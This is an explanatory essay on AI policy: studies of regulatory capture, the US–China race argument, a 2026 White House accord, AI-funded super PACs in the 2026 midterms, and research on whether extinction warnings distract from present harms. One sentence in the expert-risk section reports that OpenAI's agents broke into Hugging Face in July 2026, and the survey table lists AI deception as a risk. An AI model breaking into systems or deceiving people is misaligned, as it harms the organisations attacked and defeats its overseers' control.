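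Wei and colleagues also asked what regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. This makes accusations of capture harder to settle, since someone who thinks the main purpose of AI policy is innovation will see a weak law as a success.

Some lobbying leaves a public record. When a US federal agency plans a rule, or wants information before deciding whether to write one, it usually invites public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked in these comments for signs of "information capture", in which an industry gains control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material that others can't match. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and used a language model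 to extract the sources the comments cited.

Tran and colleagues found little support for this in the comments alone. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses relied mainly on websites, and only private individuals cited fewer sources. Tran and colleagues say this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The criticism is only partly fair, because their business category also includes companies other than the AI developers that have made such calls.

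Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A developer can describe failures in its own systems without citing anything, and regulators may value that more than a list of articles they could find themselves. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and government sources about twice as often. Companies may therefore leave the formal arguments to their associations.

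Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others do, as food companies have done in public health consultations. But the 38 organisations that made more than half of all the self-citations included 13 civil society groups and nine universities as well as ten businesses. The study states at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often, but by its own figures, about 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. Businesses did stand out in that nearly two-thirds of their own research that they cited had not yet passed peer review.

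The study can't show whether the comments influenced anyone, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects has found that agencies respond more to businesses than to other commenters. Tran and colleagues also think companies have a much larger advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. On testimony, they cite Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Leach searched six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for industry-dominated ideas of the public interest.

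### The race with China

Someone can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose regulating it, because they think a Chinese lead might be more dangerous. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, a country should get ahead first, accept some risk along the way, and write the rules later from a position of strength. According to Abiri, this assumes that the lead will last, that regulation noticeably slows developers down, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

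American companies and politicians have cited the AI race to oppose several kinds of rule. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against rules that might slow Western AI. The next month, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. That spring, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing the race. One version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, but later campaigns again sought to preempt state laws.

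The argument is also common in the news. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and counted 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of regulatory capture. The national interest was one of the three most frequent justifications, along with claims that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, although they say their study does not measure how much capture there is.

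Developers gain from the argument about rivalry with China if it brings them lighter rules, and politicians gain a simple story. But the same rivalry can justify new rules. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, and each favours the policy that suits its business. Anthropic cites the rivalry to support limits on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, while Nvidia says such limits help its Chinese competitors.

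The concern is partly sound. AI is useful for spying, cyberattacks and war, and a pause that only American developers observed would let Chinese developers catch up. Abiri replies that no lead lasts long, since the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the small gap also supports the concern, because it means even a short delay can lose the lead. A brief lead could also be valuable if the country ahead used its AI to build better AI.

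Abiri's evidence that rules don't slow companies down is weaker. He cites a pilot in which 67% of participants said a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, had streamlined their work, and a study in which financial start-ups raised 15% more money after joining a regulatory sandbox. But the framework is voluntary, and a sandbox lets companies try out products under supervision, often with lighter rules. Neither result shows how much a compulsory test or waiting period would slow an AI developer down.

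The argument from China is therefore strongest against rules that would hold up training, and much weaker against rules on reporting. When Casper and colleagues compared countries on 15 measures in February 2025, China had fully adopted three (a register of models, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers). The United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. An American register of models would hardly put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese developers, who already have to register theirs.

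Abiri teaches law at Peking University, so anyone who dismisses the companies' warnings because of their interests could dismiss his reply for the same reason. Checking the three assumptions against each proposed rule is more useful.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

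A company can dismiss an auditor it dislikes without breaking any law. Existing law offers some indirect protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, so falsely claiming to have an external auditor would be risky, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its controls. Both remedies apply to false statements, so a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the arrangement truthfully would face little risk from either.

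Voluntary promises have led to binding rules before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made safety commitments at President Biden's White House. That October Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

So far, the 2026 accord looks more like a substitute for law than a step towards it. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and two months later Congress had still passed no law requiring what the companies had promised. But some companies have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, before the signing, and Amodei proposed compulsory audits in his second pacing essay, two months after Anthropic signed. The accord may still help opponents of such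 a law, who can cite it as proof that the industry regulates itself.

The external auditors could make the accord useful even without a law. If the companies publish who their auditors are, what they pay them and what the auditors find, Congress will have some of the evidence that both sides of the dispute over evidence-based policy say they want. Otherwise, legislators will know little more about the safety of frontier models than they did before the signing.

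## Election money from AI companies and investors

Only Congress can turn the promises in the White House accord into binding national rules, or stop the states from writing stricter ones. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, people who build or invest in AI funded two rival networks of political groups to influence who was elected to Congress. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter rules and wanted the states to keep their powers.

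### How the networks fit together

American law limits how much anyone can give to a candidate, but a super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A super PAC has to name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), while a nonprofit organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code doesn't. Such a nonprofit can run "issue ads", which argue about a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then name the nonprofit but not its donors.

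The Leading the Future network began in August 2025. Its main committee collects money and passes most of it to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started running ads in mid-October 2026 supporting candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of federal filings, the network copied this structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it.

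Most of the money came from four people. Transformer's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. OpenAI is not on the list. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group, though both OpenAI and Anthropic stress that they are independent of the networks.

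Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; Defending Our Values, for Republicans; and one called Public First. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026.

That gift came on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Yet the donor lists in Transformer's tracker show that Public First had passed about $24 million to the three super PACs by 30 September. If Public First kept to the condition, all of that money came from donors whom voters can't identify. Anthropic's gift could still have helped by paying for staff and issue ads, which would have freed other donors' money for elections.

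Anthropic's share of the nonprofit's income is uncertain too. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that the company had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which would make its share a quarter. Scripps News later put the share at half, which would require a second gift of about the same size. Anthropic's employees gave more openly, and Citation Needed's *Public First* counts about $3.2 million from them to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

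### Why the networks fought over preemption

The two networks differ most clearly on preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Leading the Future asks for a "national regulatory framework". Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that its candidates understand the need for one, and its supporters say a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. Reporters at NOTUS described "national regulatory framework" as a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws.

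A strict federal law could protect people better than a patchwork of weak state laws, but one with few requirements would mainly remove protections that some states already provide.

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. The White House then turned to an executive order. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that a leaked draft drew directly on a memo in which Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Constitution bars states from placing excessive burdens on trade across state lines. President Trump signed an order that December. But a president cannot repeal state laws and can only sue states and withhold some grants, so the industry still needed Congress.

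### What the filings show

Both networks announced larger sums than their super PACs reported. Leading the Future claimed $125 million by early 2026, when its filings showed about $50 million. Much of the gap was money that donors had pledged but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz had together pledged $50 million, and Brockman had pledged another $50 million, but they paid only half of each pledge in 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz paid the rest of theirs in February. Brockman withdrew his remaining $25 million pledge after many OpenAI employees objected, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. By mid-October the main committee had received $76 million.

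Adding up every committee's spending would exaggerate the total. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Counting both that money and the advertisements it paid for would count the same dollars twice. Counting only independent expenditures avoids this, because they include only money spent for or against a named candidate.

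Which network looks bigger depends on the measure. After the election, Bloomberg reported more than $63 million for Public First, using the group's own numbers, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. But Leading the Future is well ahead in independent expenditures. The Public First figure in the table adds the amounts in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

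| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money the network said it had raised or secured | $140 million | $80 million (by June) |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Public First's own total probably includes issue ads and running costs. Leading the Future's total probably includes spending on state races, such as more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

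### The Bores primary

The networks mostly stayed out of each other's races. The main exception was the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan, where Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a state assembly member and former data scientist at Palantir, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

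Its first advertisement said Bores would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI, which would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also said that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried backed him. Popular Information called that claim inaccurate, because Bores had only received donations from people in the effective altruist movement, which Bankman-Fried once supported. But the Los Angeles Times found that Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022, when he first ran for the state assembly. The claim was misleading about his current backers but had some basis in his 2022 campaign.

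A later advertisement attacked Bores from the other direction, listing his support from rich technologists and asking, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Donors who wanted lighter AI rules were paying to tell voters that Bores could not be trusted with AI safety. Public First's side said that Bores, as a computer engineer, had seen the dangers of unregulated AI and had written a law to "hold big tech accountable". It did not emphasize that its own best-known donor was a large technology company.

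Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First's network spent more supporting him, $13.2 million according to Citation Needed and $15 million according to Transformer. The two trackers may differ because they handle late or amended reports differently. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, spent at least $1.7 million supporting Bores. Its two largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, both of whom work on AI safety.

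Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had 39.1%, according to HR NEWS (2026). The AI-funded campaign against Bores had a smaller budget than the one supporting him, but a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Including that money, outside groups spent roughly $18 million to defeat Bores or elect Lasher and $15–17 million to elect Bores. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman. Nobody can tell from one four-point margin whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat or, as some observers thought, helped him by making him known as the industry's enemy.

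In any case, the victory cost Leading the Future financial support. Brockman withdrew his second gift after this race, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

### Advertisements that never mention AI

Voters in Manhattan could tell that AI was an issue in their race, but elsewhere both networks' advertisements usually didn't mention it. An advertisement from Public First's network told Utah Republicans that President Trump had said "Celeste Maloy will never let you down". An advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, began, "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn’t back down."

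Advertisers have a practical reason to do this, since voters may care more about drug prices than about federal AI law. But a voter who likes Hoyle's record on drug companies then has no reason to ask what the advertiser wants, while Hoyle can easily find out who helped her. The advertisement can therefore earn a legislator's goodwill on AI without the public debating the subject. An Anthropic-backed group and the OpenAI president's group can both benefit this way, even if the candidate has promised them nothing.

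Names such as Think Big and American Mission help to hide the connection, and the network's payments are also hard to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), which campaigns for stricter election-finance laws, complained to the FEC that these two super PACs were concealing whom they paid. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their official addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the total had passed $30 million by late October. Unlawful concealment is still only an allegation, but paying through these corporations makes it harder to see which firms produced the advertisements.

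### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 41 winners out of 48 and Public First backed 10 out of 17, but the gap may reflect which candidates each group chose rather than what its money achieved. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance can expect about 43 winners even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future had 41 when Bloomberg reported its results, with two races still undecided.

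Its actual spending was similarly cautious. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

Leading the Future's network lost its riskier bets. It spent about $5.2 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. Earlier reports put the total between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, possibly because some filings arrived late. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republican House candidates the network backed, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost after receiving over $500,000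 each.

Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because the winner of the dominant party's primary in a safe district is all but certain to win the seat. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana after a Leading the Future group spent $877,000 on his opponent, told the Los Angeles Times, "I got crushed." But he lost by 30 points, so he might have lost even without the advertisements.

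Winning candidates may also take positions their donors dislike. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Public First could claim more obvious allies in Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws and will now enter the House. But neither network needs a member's full agreement to benefit. A group that wants to weaken a bill may need only a sympathetic hearing, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and is much easier to block than to pass.

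Money can also influence legislators before anyone spends it. If a politician drops an AI bill because she has seen what happened to Bores, no filing will record it. Leading the Future's main committee still had almost $24 million in mid-October.

### Beside lobbying, Meta, crypto and Musk

Registered lobbying, in which companies pay people to argue their case to officials, costs far less than this election spending. In their disclosures to Congress for 2024, OpenAI reported about $1.8 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic about $0.7 million and Meta about $24 million. On a single day in September 2025, the Brockmans gave Leading the Future about 14 times what OpenAI had spent on lobbying in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied more since then. Lobbying costs less because a lobbyist needs a few hours of an official's time, while a super PAC has to buy television advertising, so the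 lower cost doesn't mean that lobbying matters less.

Meta set up its own committees, aimed mainly at state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another tracker, lists Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, which had spent a combined $1.9 million by June. Meta had put $45 million into another committee and $20 million into a fourth, but both were still dormant.

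The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, are smaller than some other spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than $445 million, nearly four times the combined total reported for the two networks. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so his spending can't be counted as AI money in the same sense.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits at over $180 million. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* counts more than $207 million because it includes other recipients, among them Trump, with $42 million. Andreessen and Horowitz alone gave $116 million during the cycle, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, so more than half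 of their political money went to recipients other than Leading the Future.

Much of this money went to the losing side. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Fairshake spent $64 million against the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown and that Musk spent $205 million in Texas on a Senate candidate who lost. Brown had campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, as had the Democrat who won the governorship of Texas. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, so the results may not show the revolt against AI that campaigners for regulation described. The votes in 43 cities to restrict data centres are clearer evidence of a backlash, because people there were voting on the issue itself.

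### Whether two rivals represent the public

Opposing donors can help voters. Without Public First, Bores would have had far less money to answer an $8 million attack. But both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology industry money, so the competition between them represents only some of what voters might want.

Leading the Future leaves out people who want their state to act while Congress does nothing. Public First wants transparency from frontier developers and limits on chip exports, and it opposes preemption of state laws. These aims offer little to someone who wants a pause in AI development, has lost work to AI or doesn't want a data centre next door. Neither network represents people who distrust both Silicon Valley and federal regulators.

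The best defence of Anthropic's spending is that the company paid to promote rules that would bind it too. Laws such as the RAISE Act apply to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and a company that cared only about near-term profit could have kept its $20 million and let Leading the Future campaign for lighter rules. This defence is fairly strong for rules that would bind all frontier developers, even if less careful rivals would pay more to comply. It doesn't work for export controls, which would mainly hurt other companies.

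Leading the Future's donors can cite the race with China and argue that a single national rulebook would help start-ups that can't afford lawyers to handle fifty states' laws. They may believe this, but they have also invested in companies that would gain directly from lighter rules. Both networks are asking voters to accept that what benefits their donors also benefits the country.

Groups outside the two networks also campaigned. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that launched in June to counter groups such as Leading the Future, spent over $1 million each against Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez in California. Both candidates lost. The progressive group Demand Progress built a website, AI Money Watch, to show voters which candidates the AI industry was spending money to help. Common Dreams reports that the site tracks Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC. Voters who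 relied on the site alone could miss the $15 million that Public First's network spent for Bores.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that unlimited spending drowns out ordinary voters, and it wants fuller disclosure and an end to the legal framework that permits it. The midterm results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since voters rejected many of the candidates the largest donors supported. The results are much weaker evidence about primaries, where fewer people vote, or about what legislators do after the election.

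The Democratic Party has since tried a narrower remedy. Libnanews reports that candidates who want to join the party's official 2028 presidential primary debates must promise to denounce ads that super PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits buy to help them or attack their Democratic rivals. The rule doesn't cover ads that only discuss a policy, so Build American AI and Public First Action could keep running those without naming their donors.

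## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the United Nations that systems like their own could endanger humanity, while candidates in the 2026 midterms were campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were discussing existential risk again "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today" (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). She gave the example of military AI, which armies already use to kill people. She thinks people in Silicon Valley are more comfortable talking about extinction than about surveillance, hacking or the environmental damage from data centres.

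### The distraction claim

Critics have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. That March, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a six-month pause in AI development. In May, leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial soon objected that such talk feeds an international race to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate.

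*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several other versions of the distraction argument. Timnit Gebru, the researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020, saw warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said the warnings draw attention from things that matter now. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians also benefit, because talk of the future hides their failure to deal with today's problems. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, agreed that current problems should come first, although he was speaking for one of the companies the other critics distrust.

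The claim combines four premises:

1. Legislators, journalists, donors and the public have limited attention.
2. Existential risk takes up some of it.
3. Without existential risk, that attention would go to present harms.
4. AI companies gain from the shift.

Talk of extinction could distract from present harms even if no company gained from it, and any company that did gain need not have planned it. The distraction argument most needs evidence that the attention would otherwise go to present harms, since someone who reads an article about rogue AI might otherwise have read about something unrelated, such as football.

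A hypothetical committee of legislators holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a series of warnings about extinction, it holds 20, with eight on extinction and 12 on present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 100% to 60%, but the committee now holds two more hearings on them than before. If it had kept to ten hearings and given four to extinction, it would have held four fewer on present harms.

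Swoboda and colleagues find the claim largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction spread, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both. They also find limited evidence that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. That conclusion was easier to defend in January 2025 than after September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI steered discussion towards those risks at the United Nations. The paper also has a conflict of interest, because its co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

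### What frightening headlines do to readers

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

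Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that all three sets would be similarly well written. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

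The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, and a dash means the article gives no estimate.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
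| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in Study 1 it rose. All groups in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

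In Study 2, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051; the usual limit is 0.05). The larger Study 3 found no such drop, so chance is a likely explanation. But everyone in Study 3 was American, while half the people in Study 2 were British, and British readers may have reacted differently. The phrase "do not distract" in the article's title is therefore a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

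The design also leaves out the competition for attention that critics worry about. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor with one free page has to choose between them. The control group read nothing, but a newspaper that drops a story about extinction will print something else. Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also much less exposure than three years of news.

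Research on climate change suggests that people can stay worried about a problem while discussing it less and paying less attention to news about it. Some psychologists believe people have a "finite pool of worry", so that fear of one threat leaves less room for others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed 1,858 British residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little decline in their concern about the climate. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. If both findings are right, legislators might do less about a problem as attention to it falls, and a survey of concern would not reveal the change.

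### Legislatures, newsrooms and donors

The early evidence from governments is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on catastrophe, and three of its four round tables on risks covered related subjects. Its organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. A few days before the summit, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order, along with several laws on deepfakes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in 2024, as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

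They also rely on an analysis of attention in 2023, which found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady since the warnings began. It estimated that when interest in existential risk was higher, there tended to be fewer searches about copyright but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis adjusted for general interest in AI, but other factors may have influenced both kinds of search, so these estimates are weak evidence.

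Grants also continued after the open letters. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, up from $570,000 in 2021. In October 2023, the group's founder, Joy Buolamwini, nevertheless warned that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts money and legislators' attention. A foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the letters appeared. But American foundations were still starting large programmes two years later, including the $500 million Humanity AI.

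In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. They checked which of 24 risks each document addressed and in how much detail. Security, robustness (whether a system works reliably) and failures of governance came up most often. Environmental damage, the devaluation of human work and dangers from many AI agents interacting rarely came up.

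The distinction between present and future harms does not explain well which risks got attention. Critics of extinction talk could point to the neglect of work and the environment, but interacting agents, a risk that interests many AI safety researchers, got little attention too. Security and robustness, which got more, matter for products already on sale. Most documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences, so even the popular subjects have received little detailed policy.

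Hung and colleagues warn that rare mentions don't prove weak protection, because the documents leave out general laws, such as those against discrimination, that apply to AI without naming it. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also classified the documents they used. More important for the distraction claim, they pooled six years of documents, so readers can't tell from the totals whether attention moved after the letters of 2023. Splitting the same documents by year would be an easy and useful test.

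News coverage of AI has focused less on existential risks than the critics' complaints suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model extracted 47,731 descriptions of harm from 16,312 articles. Harms to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms. Existential risks made up 6.7% of the coverage in North America and 9.0% in Europe.

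These shares are small, but they may be larger in what influential people read. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls, and legislators and donors are more likely than most people to pay for news. As in the example of the committee hearings, we also can't tell from a share of 7% what editors would have printed instead.

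On this evidence, talk of extinction has probably not crowded out attention to present harms overall. The weaker claim, that it does so in particular decisions where space is limited, is harder to dismiss. The British summit, for example, had four round tables on risks, and each one about catastrophe left less room for other topics.

### Which risks specialists fear most

Talk of extinction would be a worse distraction if specialists thought the future dangers were minor. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and how much it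 would do if they took practical and affordable precautions.

| Risk | Expected severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
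| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The top five risks are almost tied on severity, so their order matters less than the fact that they include both present and future harms. False information is already common, while dangerous capabilities are mainly a worry about more advanced systems. Concentration of power is both a present and a future concern. When the experts each picked three main concerns from the full list, no risk came close to a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

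A future danger can also become a present one. In 2023, the idea of an AI system breaking into companies by itself was mostly speculation, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The study doesn't show that experts expect extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a wave of fraud could qualify through financial losses alone. The study's five-year period also excludes dangers that experts expect later in the century.

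The percentages may well be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, which worried people are more likely to do. They also estimated severity only for risks in their own specialities, and people tend to consider their own speciality important. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier forecasting studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis. These problems cast more doubt on the percentages than on the finding that specialists' main fears include both present and future dangers.

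*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that damage from existing AI systems may magnify other threats to humanity. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health agencies, people might ignore official advice in a severe pandemic. On this argument, someone who cares only about human survival still has a reason to work on misinformation.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

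Researchers remain divided between AI ethics, where most study injustice and harms that have already happened, and AI safety, where they try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analyzed co-authorship and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If the fields were the same size and people chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. The gap need not come from hostility, since most researchers work with people who share their training, but it does mean that few have to defend their priorities to a co-author from the other field.

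Researchers in the two fields are more divided than the subjects they study. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from both fields, found several research problems that they share, and proposed these as a basis for cooperation.

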